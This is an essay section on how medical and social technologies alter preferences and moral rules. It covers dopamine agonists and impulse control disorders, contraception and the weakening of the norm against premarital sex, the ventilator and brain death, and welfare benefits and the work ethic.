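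The DOMINION study gave the first large estimate of how common these impulse control disorders are. Researchers interviewed 3,090 medicated patients in the United States and Canada and found at least one disorder in 13.6% of them. Compulsive buying affected 5.7%, gambling 5.0%, binge eating 4.3% and compulsive sexual behaviour 3.5%. Among patients taking a dopamine agonist, 17.1% had at least one disorder, compared with 6.9% of the rest. A manufacturer supported the study, but the researchers chose patients at random from those attending scheduled clinic visits, according to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*.

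DOMINION assessed each patient only once, so a patient who had stopped taking an agonist because of gambling, and had recovered, would have been counted as a healthy non-user. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Corvol et al., 2018) avoided this problem by following 411 French patients, all diagnosed within the previous five years, for an average of 3.3 years and interviewing them every year. At the start, 306 of them had no impulse control disorder, and 94 of those later developed one.

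| French patients with no disorder at the start | Had taken an agonist | Had never taken one |
|---|---|---|
| New cases | 90 | 4 |
| New cases per 1,000 person-years | 119 | 26 |
| Estimated share developing a disorder within five years | 51.5% | 12.4% |

The five-year estimates are higher than the raw proportion of 94 out of 306 because many patients had not yet been in the study for five years, and the calculation allows for cases they might still develop. The estimate for people who had never taken an agonist is based on four cases, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 4.8% to 30%.

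Half of all users is probably too high a figure for Parkinson's patients in general, because the participants were fairly young and younger patients are more prone to these disorders. The researchers also identified cases with a single item on a standard Parkinson's rating scale, according to MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's patients may be higher than thought*, and such a brief measure can pick up mild problems as well as severe ones. *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease and RBD* describes a British cohort in which between 21% and 25% of patients screened positive at each visit. When researchers interviewed people who had screened positive, only 10% met the formal criteria for a disorder, and another 33% had milder symptoms. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) used the same item as the French study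 on 470 patients in Luxembourg and found problems in 15.4% of agonist users and 6.9% of the others. The difference between users and non-users is more consistent across these studies than the rates themselves.

### Drug, disease or personality

None of these studies assigned the drugs at random. Doctors are more likely to give agonists to younger patients, so some of the difference would exist even if the drugs were harmless. A rough calculation shows how much an imbalance of this kind could explain. Suppose risk-prone patients develop a disorder three times as often as others, and make up half of the users but only a tenth of the non-users. The ratio between the two groups' rates would then be

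(0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1) = 2.0 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

The yearly rates in the French study differ by a factor of 4.6, so even a large imbalance would leave much of the gap unexplained. But the study had few non-users, which weakens this argument. Corvol and colleagues estimated that disorders were 4.23 times as common among people who had ever taken an agonist, with a margin of error from 1.78 to 10.09.

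Parkinson's alone does not seem to explain these disorders. Two studies compared newly diagnosed, untreated patients with healthy people and found no difference in symptoms of the disorders. People without Parkinson's also develop them when they take dopamine agonists. *Treatment of Prolactinoma* cites a study in which 8% of treated patients screened positive for hypersexuality, compared with none of the controls. The disease may still make patients more vulnerable to the drug, and so may temperament. In the Spanish study reported in *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, patients with compulsions were more likely than those without to have a history of such problems and to have been impulsive before they fell ill.

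The effect of dose is stronger evidence. In the French cohort, a higher average daily dose and a longer period of treatment were each associated with more disorders. Personality could explain that only if impulsive patients also received larger doses. Severity is a more plausible alternative explanation, since doctors raise the dose as Parkinson's progresses. But they also raise the dose of levodopa, so if advancing disease were the cause, both drugs should have shown the pattern. Corvol and colleagues found no strong link between levodopa and the disorders.

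Other studies have mixed results. DOMINION found no relation with dose. Most of the studies that Grall-Bronnec and colleagues reviewed did find one, but their results on length of treatment conflict. In one study of restless legs, where doses were three to five times lower than in comparable studies, 2% of treated patients had a disorder, compared with 2.5% of untreated ones. This would fit with low doses being fairly safe, but a single study can't establish it.

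Recovery after stopping is the best evidence that the drugs cause the cravings, because it compares patients with themselves. Parkinson's and an impulsive temperament both persist after someone stops taking pramipexole, so they are unlikely to explain the recovery. The French researchers followed 30 people with an impulse control disorder who stopped their agonist, and half no longer had the disorder after a year, according to the American Academy of Neurology's *Half of Those on Parkinson’s Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018). Ms. A's relapse on ropinirole adds a second comparison within the same patient.

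Some of that recovery might have happened anyway. People tend to stop a drug when their problems are at their worst, and they may also hand their bank cards to a spouse. A trial that randomly assigned patients to stop taking agonists would show how much of the improvement comes from stopping. Even so, something other than the drug is unlikely to explain all three findings: the difference between users and non-users, the rise with dose and the recovery after stopping. The evidence for a causal effect is strong, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

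Under-reporting affects the estimated size of the problem most. Patients may be ashamed, or may not connect a shopping habit with a drug they started long before. In one study, the disorders typically began 23 months after the first dose. If agonist users and non-users under-report equally, the true rates are higher than the published ones, but the ratio between them is the same. If doctors question agonist users more closely because of the published warnings, the published ratio is too high.

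### A want that the patient may disown

Ms. A's options had hardly changed, since she had been visiting casinos before she took pramipexole. A change in her beliefs is harder to rule out. A drug that makes people learn more from wins than from losses could lead a gambler to overestimate her chances, and she would then gamble more without valuing money or excitement any differently.

Two findings do not depend on a mistaken belief about odds. In experiments on waiting for rewards, researchers offer a choice such as $50 today or $80 next month, so everyone knows what they would get and when. Patients with impulse control disorders favour the immediate reward more than control subjects do when both groups are on an agonist. Another study found that medicated patients with hypersexuality felt more sexual desire after seeing sexual material than unmedicated patients did.

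Patients may also have lost the ability to resist wants that are no stronger than before. Grall-Bronnec and colleagues describe a brain imaging study in which agonists reduced activity in areas involved in impulse control among patients who had become pathological gamblers, compared with other Parkinson's patients. Stronger urges and weaker restraint probably occur together. Both count as changed preferences under Bowles's definition, which covers compulsions as well as considered choices.

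People can want something more without enjoying it more. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has long argued that dopamine drives wanting, while pleasure depends largely on other systems in the brain. Ms. A's eating fits that account well, because she felt driven to eat large amounts of junk food but no longer enjoyed even her favourite dishes. Her gambling fits it less well, because she felt euphoric at the casino. One patient isn't enough to confirm or refute the theory, but her case shows that an agonist can make someone want something more while enjoying it less.

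She didn't endorse either desire. She knew that the gambling was wrong and harmful, and she felt as if someone had programmed her to do it. Her standards about money and family seem to have stayed the same even as she acted against them, so in this report's terms, her preferences changed but, as far as anyone can tell, her values didn't.

Other patients object less. The neurologist Laura Boylan, who wrote an editorial on the French study, notes that some "may not even consider the disorders a problem". A man who spends every night on gambling sites may not realize how much time and money he is spending, or he may realize it and think he can afford it. Or he may have come to think that a life with more gambling is better. Only in this last case has what he endorses changed along with what he craves. Clinical studies rarely separate these cases, and patients and their relatives often give different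 accounts.

In KevinMD's *A cautionary tale about pramipexole* (2025), an anonymous patient who took the drug calls the change "a neurological hijacking" and says people may notice it only when they are already deep in it. The patient made this judgement afterwards, and patients who were happy with the change have less reason to publish an account. Still, a later judgement has some advantage over one made on the drug, because the drug may have influenced the patient's judgement as well as the craving.

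The cravings are also less permanent than "preference" might suggest. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes would call a want state-dependent if it disappears with the situation that produced it, and Ms. A's disappeared in about two weeks. But patients take these drugs every day for years, and half of those who stopped in the French cohort still had a disorder a year later. Ms. A's cravings also persisted across settings. When she had neither a casino nor a computer within reach, she bought $100 worth of scratch-off lottery tickets.

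### What patients learn before they agree

European regulators were discussing warnings for the whole class of drugs by 2005. In *Dopamine agonists* (2007), Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) told doctors about gambling and hypersexuality, but described them as possibly "rare" effects. After a BBC investigation, the MHRA began reviewing the warnings on eight agonists in 2026. It also confirmed it would change "rare" to "common" in the product information, according to Parkinson's UK's *Spotlight on impulse control behaviours and disorders in people with Parkinson's*.

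In Europe, "common" usually means that a side effect affects 1 to 10 in every 100 patients. DOMINION's rate among agonist users was 17 in 100, or about 10 in 100 after subtracting the rate among other patients. The new label is much closer to the evidence but may still be a little low.

In February 2026 a European medicines committee decided to add aggressive behaviour to the ropinirole warning, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Scientific conclusions and grounds for the variation to the terms*. Pink Sheet's *Dopamine Agonists* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered label changes for some agonists but refused requests for a boxed warning, its most prominent kind.

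The quality standard for Parkinson's care in England asks clinicians to explain the risk of impulsive behaviour when treatment starts and at least once a year after that. In Parkinson's UK's 2025 audit, one in four patients on these or similar drugs had no recorded discussion of impulsive behaviour in the preceding year. Clinicians may have had some of these discussions without recording them, but many patients tell the charity that nobody warned them when they first got the prescription.

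Clinicians who find a disorder usually lower the dose or withdraw the agonist, often giving more levodopa to compensate. Stopping the agonist can cause anxiety, panic attacks, depression and a craving for the drug itself, so European product information advises doctors to consider tapering it. Some patients stay on the drug and have the craving treated separately. Murphy (2021) describes four men who developed new and troubling sexual interests on pramipexole, three of whom were able to stay on it with such treatment. The evidence for these treatments is weak. In a randomized trial of naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, clinicians' ratings of the patients improved no more than with a placebo.

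Tavapadon, which the FDA approved in September 2026, may offer another option because it acts on D1 and D5 receptors instead of D2 and D3 (Halpern, 2026, *FDA Approves Tavapadon, First D1/D5 Agonist for Parkinson Disease*). If D3 receptors are mainly responsible for the cravings, patients on tavapadon should have fewer cravings. It is not yet safe to assume they will, because D1-type receptors also act in the reward system, and disrupting their signals there reduced similar behaviour in rodents.

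Consent is more difficult for these drugs than for one that causes nausea. A patient can decide in advance to accept some nausea in exchange for steadier hands, and she will still see it as a drawback when it comes. An agonist's side effect may alter the judgement she would use to decide whether to continue. She might feel fine about the gambling, keep taking the tablets and never mention the gambling at an appointment. Her continued use would then be poor evidence that she still accepts the trade-off she agreed to at the start.

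The European leaflet for ropinirole partly addresses this with a request that patients tell their doctor if they or their family notice unusual urges. Before the first dose, a patient could also authorize a relative to speak directly to the neurologist, let that relative see her bank statements, and agree on how much spending should lead to a lower dose.

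## The contraceptive pill, the ventilator and changed moral rules

Ms. A's cravings came from a drug that acted on her brain. Medical technologies can also change a whole society's moral rules, including for people who never use them. During the twentieth century, most Americans stopped treating sex before marriage as a disgrace, and doctors came to regard some patients with beating hearts as dead. Better contraception and the mechanical ventilator contributed to these changes, although their main purposes were to prevent pregnancies and to keep patients breathing. The pill's effect is less clearly unintended, because some of the campaigners behind it hoped to change women's lives.

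### Why parents taught shame

Courts in colonial New England spent much of their time prosecuting sex outside marriage, which accounted for 69% of criminal cases in New Haven between 1710 and 1750. A child born outside marriage was also expensive. A working woman in Paris in the 1860s earned between 250 and 600 francs a year. Rent, clothing, laundry, heat and light took about 300, and a wet nurse would have cost another 300. If the mother could not pay, the parish or the state often had to. In eighteenth-century Ireland, churchwardens employed women known as "lifters" to leave abandoned babies in a neighbouring parish, which then had to support them.

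Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner (2014), in *From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years*, argue that parents, churches and states taught shame because of these costs, and taught less of it as contraception improved. In their economic model, a teenage girl has sex if her enjoyment of it exceeds a threshold:

l* = q (C + S − P)

Here q is the chance that she becomes pregnant as a teenager, and C is how much a birth would reduce her later earnings and marriage prospects. S is the shame her parents have taught her to feel about having a child outside marriage. P is the relief from that shame when many of her friends are having sex too.

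Suppose that C is 10, S is 6 and P is 1, in arbitrary units of well-being. If q is 45%, the threshold is 0.45 × 15 = 6.75. If better contraception reduces q to 20%, the threshold drops to 0.20 × 15 = 3. A girl who would get 5 units of enjoyment now has sex, although she would feel as ashamed of a pregnancy as before. If her parents have taught her half as much shame, so that S is 3, the threshold falls to 2.4. A girl who would get 2.5 units then changes her decision because her preferences are different.

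Parents choose how much effort s to put into teaching shame. They stop where a little more effort would cost them as much as it is worth:

q² × f(l*) × S′(s) × D = V′(s)

D is the parents' own loss if their daughter has a child outside marriage, S′(s) is the shame that a little more effort adds, and V′(s) is the burden of that effort on the parents. f(l*) measures how many girls are close enough to the threshold that a little more shame would change their decision. The chance of pregnancy, q, enters twice. The girl expects to feel the shame only if she becomes pregnant, so the threat deters her less when pregnancy is unlikely. And a girl who is deterred would probably not have become pregnant anyway. When q falls from 45% to 20%, q² falls from about 0.20 to 0.04, so teaching shame benefits the parents about a fifth as much if nothing else changes.

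The parents' tastes stay the same. They respond to a lower risk, as Stigler and Becker would expect, but their response changes their daughters' preferences.

In an extended version of the model, a church or state that wants fewer births outside marriage makes parents feel disgraced if their daughter has one, and it also eases this pressure as the risk of such births falls. Some of the history fits the model. The US Supreme Court began removing the legal disadvantages of illegitimate children in 1968, and in 1971 the German Protestant Church implied that couples who intended to marry could decide about sex for themselves. But the Catholic Church continued to oppose nearly all contraception, so a lower risk does not lead every institution to change its teaching.

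### What Americans did and what they approved of

Behaviour changed well before opinion did. The approval figures below are the share of all women who told pollsters that sex before marriage was not wrong, or wrong only sometimes.

| | Women who had had premarital sex by age 19 | Women who approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 6% | no survey |
| 1968 | about 40% | 15% |
| 1983 | 73% | 45% |
| 2002 | 75% | not given |

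About half of the century's increase in premarital sex had thus happened by 1968, when the pill was only beginning to reach unmarried women. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues model contraception in general rather than the pill alone. They estimate that a sexually active teenager's yearly chance of pregnancy fell from 72% in 1900 to 28% in 2002, mostly because more teenagers used contraception and existing methods improved. They think the pill had a very small effect on teenagers. But their estimate relies on the method women used the first time they had sex, and many women started taking the pill later. Among unmarried American women aged 18 or 19 who had had sex, 60% had used the pill by 1976.

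In the researchers' model, the falling risk raises the share of girls who have premarital sex from 26% to 64%. The starting figure is much too high, and adding the church lowers it only to 17%. The simulation can still show how much of the increase depends on weaker shame. If parents had kept teaching as much shame as in 1900, 53% of girls would have had sex by the end instead of 64%. If parents in 1900 had taught as little shame as modern parents do, 43% would have had sex then instead of 26%. Changed preferences therefore account for 11 to 17 points of the 38-point rise, depending on the order of the calculation, and the rest comes mainly from the lower risk. These are results from the model, not measurements of what happened in the United States.

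The model also puts the change in shame too late. In the simulation, parents teach about as much shame as ever until the 1980s, whereas approval among American women had already tripled by 1983. In the model, a lower risk makes the teaching less worthwhile, but it also brings more girls close to the threshold, where the teaching has most effect, and these two effects roughly cancel out until the 1980s.

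Upbringing alone also cannot explain so fast a change. Suppose that women who came of age after 1968 made up a third of all adult women in 1983, and that 15% of the older women still approved. Even if all the younger women had approved, the total would have been only 1/3 + (2/3 × 15%), or about 43%. Some women who had grown up under the old rule must have changed their minds, unless differences between the surveys explain part of the rise. The model does not allow for women changing their minds, because in it girls learn their shame in childhood. It also has no separate measure of approval and assumes that women who had premarital sex approve of it.

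There is some direct evidence that shame affects conduct. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues used a survey of American teenagers interviewed in the mid-1990s and again about a year or two later. They combined answers to eleven questions, about topics such as religion and how a girl would feel about a pregnancy, into one measure of shame. Among girls who had not had sex by the first interview, those whose shame was one standard deviation lower were about 5 percentage points more likely to have sex before the second. The study was observational, so family life or temperament may explain part of the link.

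A better test would follow girls who move. In a thought experiment with the model, a girl raised where contraception is poor emigrates at 15 to a country where it is good. She is less likely to have sex than girls born there, even though she now has the same contraceptives. Comparing real immigrants with girls born in the country would help separate the effect of upbringing from that of present circumstances, as it did with the shoppers who took their favourite brands to a new region. Immigrants also bring their religion and often their parents, so the comparison would have to account for both.

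### Evidence from state laws on the pill

The US Food and Drug Administration approved the pill as a contraceptive in 1960. Married women took it up quickly, but doctors could not legally prescribe it to an unmarried minor without her parents' consent, and in most states a woman was a minor until 21. Between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s, states lowered the age of majority or let younger women consent to their own treatment. The changes came at different times in different states, so economists could compare women of the same age whose access depended on where they were born.

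In *The Power of the Pill*, Goldin and Katz (2002) applied this comparison to 60,714 female college graduates born between 1935 and 1957. The share who married before 23 fell by about 2 percentage points more in states that had opened access to the pill by the time the women were 18, and by 3 points more where they had access by 17. The overall share fell by 8.7 points between women born in the 1940s and those born in the early 1950s, so the laws could account for roughly a quarter to a third of the decline.

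The pill could affect careers because women no longer had to abstain from sex or risk pregnancy during long professional training. Later marriage also left more potential partners available, so even women who never took the pill could delay marriage with less risk of not finding a suitable husband. Women made up 10% of first-year law students in 1970 and 36% in 1980. Goldin and Katz estimate that access to the pill explains most of the increase in the share of college-educated women working as lawyers or doctors between 1970 and 1990. That estimate is weaker than the one for marriage because it compares generations of women nationwide, and those generations differed in many other ways.

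Bailey, in *More Power to the Pill* (2006), used the state laws to study births and work. Women with legal access to the pill before age 21 were less likely to have a first child before 22. Access also increased the number of women in paid work and the hours they worked.

Later research has cast doubt on several of these results. Myers (2012), in *Power of the pill or power of abortion*, used statutes, court rulings and newspaper reports to establish when young women in each state gained access to the pill. Her dates differ from those of Goldin and Katz in 27 states, and she attributes most of the disagreements in this research to earlier errors. Using the corrected dates and separating access to the pill from access to abortion, she found that the pill had little or no effect on early marriage or motherhood. Legal abortion reduced the share of women who married before 19 by 4.1 percentage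 points, and by 5.5 points where minors could consent to it themselves.

Her explanation is that the pill made each sexual relationship less risky while more teenagers began having them. If twice as many teenagers have sex and each is half as likely to become pregnant, the number of pregnancies stays the same. Similarly, in the model of taught shame, births outside marriage rise slightly even though contraception improves. Abortion, by contrast, let women end pregnancies that would otherwise have led to a hurried wedding. The published version, *The Power of Abortion Policy* (Myers, 2017), again concludes that the pill fuelled the sexual revolution without substantially changing when women formed families.

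Deneault (2024), in *Power of the Pill*, used the revised dates to study education. A conventional analysis suggested that early access to the pill helped women finish college. The effect was not robust to newer methods that avoid misleading comparisons between states that changed their laws at different times, though she could not rule out a real effect. She also found that women's education was already on a different path before abortion laws changed, which is a reason for caution about comparisons based on those laws, at least for education.

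All these studies measure choices such as marrying, having a child, finishing a degree or taking a job. If a woman had always wanted to be a lawyer and could now become one without giving up sex, the data would show an effect of the pill even though her preferences had not changed. The closest evidence to a change in preferences is on family size. In 1963, 80% of non-Catholic female students wanted at least three children, and in 1973 only 29% of a comparable group did. Even those answers reflect what women thought they would have to give up for a larger family. None of the state studies described here measured whether women with earlier access to the pill judged premarital sex differently. Researchers could test this by comparing the opinions of women from early-access and late-access states many years later, when all of them had the same access.

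### Other reasons for the change

Legal changes opened access to contraceptives, and Congress also banned sex discrimination in employment in 1964 and in federally funded education in 1972. Goldin and Katz doubt that these bans started the rise in women's professional training, because the government did little to enforce the employment law until the early 1970s and issued no guidelines for the education law until 1975. They add that a fairer job market would not explain why more single women were having sex.

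Goldin and Katz call the women's movement the most difficult of these explanations to assess. It encouraged young women to aim for the same careers as men, and it grew during the same years as use of the pill. It might also have affected which states changed their laws early, but the earliest states included Georgia, Mississippi and Arkansas as well as California, and states lowered the age of majority in large part because the country was sending 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. The laws are therefore a reasonable natural experiment for the effects of access to the pill, but they do not separate the pill's effects from those of feminism in the country as a whole.

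Women's growing earnings could have made premarital sex either less or more common. In the model of taught shame, closing the pay gap reduces premarital sex from 64% to 61%, because a birth then costs a woman more. Outside the model, a woman with her own income depends less on a husband and on her parents' approval, so she may care less about a rule that husbands and parents enforced.

Better contraception probably weakened the norm against premarital sex, since it removed much of the practical reason for teaching the norm. It is unknown how much of the change in moral judgement contraception caused, and the pill's share is even less certain.

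### The ventilator and the definition of death

The mechanical ventilator, which came into use in the early 1950s, pumps air into the lungs of patients who cannot breathe. Doctors soon had patients whose hearts were still beating although recordings showed no electrical activity in their brains. Until then, breathing, heartbeat and brain function had nearly always failed within minutes of each other, so it seldom mattered which one defined death.

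*Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022) describes the uncertainty in the 1950s about how to treat comatose patients. In 1955 the neurologist C. Miller Fisher described comatose patients for whom doctors "had no language". Two years later anaesthesiologists asked Pope Pius XII how to treat such patients, and he left the precise definition of death to doctors. One American newspaper took his statement to mean that doctors could do everything possible to keep a patient alive, and another that they could stop.

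Transplant surgery made it more urgent to decide whether a patient on a ventilator without brain function was dead. Surgeons carried out the first successful kidney transplant in 1954 and the first heart transplant in 1967. They could take a vital organ only from a dead donor, but organs deteriorate quickly once the blood stops flowing. Patients without brain function on ventilators would be ideal donors if doctors could call them dead. At a symposium in 1966, experts disagreed about whether to redefine death, and some warned against doing so merely to obtain organs.

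A committee at Harvard Medical School proposed criteria for determining death in 1968. Its chairman, Henry Beecher, was mainly concerned with what to do for patients in a seemingly irreversible coma. The neurologist Robert Schwab had been interested since the 1940s in using brain recordings to identify death. Other members wanted criteria that would not hold back transplantation, though the committee avoided presenting this as its purpose. Doctors adopted the criteria quickly. Critics have since objected that the committee gave too much weight to the need for organs and said too little about what death is.

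The new criterion also created duties that would have made little sense in 1940. The committee advised that the doctors who declare a patient dead should take no part in the transplant. Doctors had to learn to test for brain death and to explain it to relatives who could see the patient's chest rising and falling. Families had to decide about donation while the body was still warm.

### Restarting the blood flow after death

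A newer procedure has reopened the question of when a person is dead. Under a 1981 model law that most US states have adopted in some form, a person is dead if circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or if the whole brain has irreversibly stopped functioning. Many organ donors meet the first criterion, after doctors withdraw life support and the heart stops. The team typically waits about five minutes before declaring death, while the organs go without oxygen.

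In normothermic regional perfusion (NRP), surgeons then use a pump to send warm, oxygenated blood through the donor's abdomen and sometimes the chest, where the heart may start beating again. They block the arteries to the brain so that the blood does not reach it. The organs recover before removal, and surgeons can see how well they work.

In 2021 the American College of Physicians called for a pause in the practice. It objected that restarting circulation reverses the condition doctors had used to declare the patient dead, and that blocking the arteries to the brain ensures that the brain dies. Defenders reply that the patient's own circulation had ended permanently, because it would not have restarted by itself and everyone had agreed not to attempt resuscitation. In their view, the pump preserves organs in a dead body. Spain and France use the abdominal form widely.

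The disagreement comes partly from having two criteria for death. If death is simply the end of circulation, it is hard to explain why a donor whose heart is beating again in the chest is still dead. If the end of circulation matters only because the brain dies without blood, the waiting period has to be long enough for the brain to be beyond recovery. It is doubtful that five minutes is long enough, which is why the blocked arteries matter so much. Few people had to choose between these views before surgeons began restoring circulation in donors' bodies after death was declared.

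### When people do not know which rule applies

Some technologies change moral habits without much argument, while others cause years of distress. In an influential earlier theory, Tsjalling Swierstra and colleagues argue that technology disturbs moral routines, which people then debate until they settle into new ones. Nickel and colleagues find this incomplete, because people can replace one routine with another as calmly as they adjust to a new city, and a technology can alarm them before anybody has used it.

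Nickel and colleagues propose that disruption comes from moral uncertainty, meaning confusion about which values apply to a situation or how to apply them. It often begins with the people who must decide whether to use the technology. The confusion is unpleasant and makes it hard to act, so these people look for new concepts or rules that others will accept too. This search, which Nickel and colleagues call moral inquiry, ends when a group finds an answer it can share or when the matter becomes a political dispute between fixed positions.

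Brain death fits this account closely. The doctors who ran the ventilators were confused before the general public was, and they lacked both a concept and a rule. They appealed to the pope, held conferences and formed a committee, and the resulting criterion let them act again. NRP has begun in much the same way, with doctors disagreeing about how to describe what they are doing.

The pill fits less well, although there was certainly uncertainty about it. Students and staff at a Californian university did not know whether the campus health service should provide it. British doctors argued over whether prescribing it for social reasons counted as medicine. The questions also differed from group to group. Many Black American women distrusted birth control clinics because of a history of coercion, but also had to resist Black nationalist leaders who wanted them to have more children.

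But conduct had been changing for decades before these debates. A couple could worry less about pregnancy, or a mother could lecture her daughter a little less than her own mother had lectured her, without being confused about anything. In the model of taught shame, everyone knows the risks and acts accordingly, and the norm still weakens. Moral uncertainty helps explain why the pill upset particular people so much, but the old rule could have lost its influence without it.

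The account is also difficult to test. Nickel and colleagues maintain that disrupted moral behaviour always involves a moment of uncertainty, but they also use uncertainty to define disruption. They chose three cases that other writers had already called revolutions, the third being the home pregnancy test. A stronger test would include technologies that changed moral rules quietly, and check whether uncertainty really was absent. They do give one useful contrast in software that helped cars cheat on emissions tests, which caused outrage but little uncertainty because nearly everyone knew it was wrong.

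### A weaker rule or a different concept

The rule against premarital sex lost much of its force. People in 1983 meant the same thing by "sex before marriage" as people in 1900 had, but they minded it less. Those who would still approve if contraception became unreliable again had changed their values (θ in the notation used for the late parents). Others may have approved only because they believed sex had become safe, in which case their beliefs had changed instead.

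Surgeons in 1970 opposed taking a heart from a living patient as firmly as surgeons in 1950 had, but the concept of brain death had changed which patients they counted as dead. The same rule therefore permitted a procedure it had once forbidden. A survey asking whether it is wrong to take vital organs from the living would probably have missed this change, because people would have given the same answer while meaning something different by "living". Researchers who study patients' quality of life try to remove such shifts in the meaning of a question, but here the shift is the moral change.

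The two kinds of change also differ in who brings them about. Millions of parents and daughters weakened the rule on premarital sex, mostly without consulting anybody, whereas a committee wrote the criteria for brain death. Most people have never had to form an opinion on those criteria, and those who do may reject the new concept while sharing the old rule. New Jersey law allows for this by requiring doctors to wait until the heart stops before declaring death if the patient's religion does not accept brain death.

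## Disability benefits, cash payments and the value placed on work

Parents who taught their daughters to be ashamed of a pregnancy outside marriage had an economic motive. Some economists think the same is true of parents who teach their children to be ashamed of living on benefits. If they are right, a generous welfare state could weaken the work ethic. When the government supports people who fail to find or keep a job, parents lose less if their child doesn't work, so they may put less effort into teaching the child to value work. This effect would be unintended, since governments pay benefits to protect people from poverty.

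The hypothesis concerns what people value, but most of the evidence concerns who claims benefits and who works.

### Why the effects seemed to come late

Western European countries expanded their benefits and raised taxes on wages mainly between the late 1940s and the late 1970s. According to *Raising Children to Work Hard* (Lindbeck and Nyberg, 2006), clear signs that this reduced work appeared only in the 1980s and 1990s. Until the mid-1970s, average working hours were about the same in the United States and the European Union. American hours then stayed roughly constant while European hours kept falling, even after European benefits stopped getting more generous. Between 1980 and 1999, the share of working-age people on benefits rose from 15% to 20% in the EU and fell from about 15% to 14% in the United States.

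Lindbeck and Nyberg suggest that people raised with a strong work norm kept following it after the incentives changed, and that the norm then gradually weakened. They cite a Swedish study of paid sick leave that fits this account. After adjusting for age, income and the business cycle, the share of people who took at least one sick day in a year was 25 percentage points higher among younger people than among those born twenty years before them.

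Another explanation for the delay is that people may need years to find out what they are entitled to. The economist Edward Prescott attributes most of the gap in working hours to taxes, and others point to laws that shortened the working year.

### Shame that depends on how many people claim

Lindbeck, Nyberg and Weibull (1999), in *Social Norms and Economic Incentives in the Welfare State*, treat living off one's own work as a social norm that gets stronger as more people follow it. The shame of living on benefits therefore falls as more people claim them. In a simplified version of the model, anyone can choose between a job and a benefit, and a person chooses the benefit if

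ℓ > (W − B) + S × (1 − x)

Here ℓ is what free time is worth to her, W is the wage after tax, B is the benefit, and S is the shame she would feel if nobody else claimed, all in euros a month. The share of the population on benefits is x.

Suppose W is 2,000, B is 1,200 and S is 1,000. Free time is worth €2,000 a month to 10% of people, €1,400 to another 50% and €400 to the other 40%. Two outcomes are then possible with the same benefit and the same people.

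| | If 10% claim | If 60% claim |
|---|---|---|
| Income given up by not working | €800 | €800 |
| Shame of claiming | €900 | €400 |
| Claiming is worthwhile if free time is worth more than | €1,700 | €1,200 |
| Resulting share of claimants | 10% | 60% |

When few people claim, the middle group works because its members find claiming too shameful. Once most of them claim, the rest no longer find it shameful enough to keep working. The tipping point is 40%, because shame is then worth €600 and people in that group are indifferent between working and claiming.

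A temporary change can therefore have lasting effects. If the government raises the benefit to €1,600, the middle group stops working even though shame is still high. Cutting the benefit back to €1,200 does not bring these people back, because shame has fallen to €400 now that so many people claim benefits. They would return to work only if the benefit fell below €1,000. A recession could have the same effect if it pushed the share of claimants above 40% for long enough to weaken the norm. In *Social Norms and Welfare State Dynamics*, Lindbeck, Nyberg and Weibull (2003) show that when the norm adjusts with a delay, a temporary shift in unemployment can keep the number of claimants high. They also find that voters who face such a norm choose less generous benefits than they otherwise would.

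The example leaves out two important features of real systems. Taxes would have to rise with the number of claimants, and doctors and officials decide who qualifies for disability benefits.

Some evidence suggests that shame works this way. Lindbeck and Nyberg cite a British study in which unemployed people were less unhappy if many people around them were also out of work. In Swiss cantons with stronger work norms, unemployed people were less satisfied with life and found jobs sooner.

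Even in the model, people's values may not change. Free time is worth €1,400 to the middle group in both outcomes. If these people work only because their neighbours would disapprove of them for claiming benefits, that disapproval is a constraint, and it has weakened. Their preferences change only if they used to feel guilty about claiming even when nobody knew, and no longer do.

### Why parents might teach less of it

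Lindbeck and Nyberg's model of upbringing explains how people could come to feel such guilt. Parents care about their children and will help a child who fails in the job market. The child knows this and makes less effort than the parents would like. Threatening to withhold help is useless, because the child knows they would give in. But if the parents have taught him to be ashamed of failing, the shame will motivate him without any threat.

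Shame also hurts children who try hard and are unlucky, so parents have a reason not to teach too much of it. For parents rich enough to give money to a child whether he succeeds or fails, the best amount of shame is

s = (1/α − 1) × ln[(I + y_h) / (I + y_l)]

α is the weight parents give to the child's well-being compared with their own, and I is their income. The child's income after tax and benefits is y_h if he succeeds and y_l if he fails. A parent with an α of 1 would teach no shame, because she would mind the child's effort and shame as much as she minded losing money herself.

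Suppose that α is 0.75, the parents' income is 4, and the child will earn 2 by succeeding or 1 by failing. The family will then have 6 or 5, and the amount of shame parents teach, s, is 0.33 × ln(6/5), or about 0.061. If the government takes 0.1 from each child who succeeds and gives 0.1 to each who fails, its budget balances when half of them succeed. The family will then have 5.9 or 5.1, and s falls to about 0.049. Parents teach about a fifth less shame because the family loses less income if the child fails.

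The model doesn't always give this result. Some parents can afford to help only a child who fails, and Lindbeck and Nyberg could not say in general how benefits would affect what these parents teach. *Work Norms and the Welfare State* (Corneo 2011) shows that more redistribution can make them teach more shame if taxes are already close to the level that raises the most revenue. A higher tax reduces what the child gains by succeeding, but the parents still want to avoid paying for his failure, so they teach more shame to make up for the weaker financial incentive.

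### What people say about hard work

The World Values Survey asks people to choose up to five qualities, such as hard work, that are especially important for children to learn at home. In one comparison of 42 countries, only 2% of Danes chose hard work, the lowest share, and the six countries with the next-lowest shares were also European welfare states. Lindbeck and Nyberg found that people in rich countries were less likely to choose hard work if their country spent more on social programmes.

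Corneo distrusts such comparisons because the wording differs between languages. Germans read "hart arbeiten", while the French read "l'application au travail", which sounds much milder, and the French choose it about twice as often. He therefore compares each country with itself over time, using surveys from 1981 onwards. In the countries he plots, the share choosing hard work has been stable or has risen. Increases in social spending had small effects that were mostly not statistically significant, and in his simplest analysis they were associated with more support for hard work. Social spending ten or twenty years earlier didn't predict the answers either.

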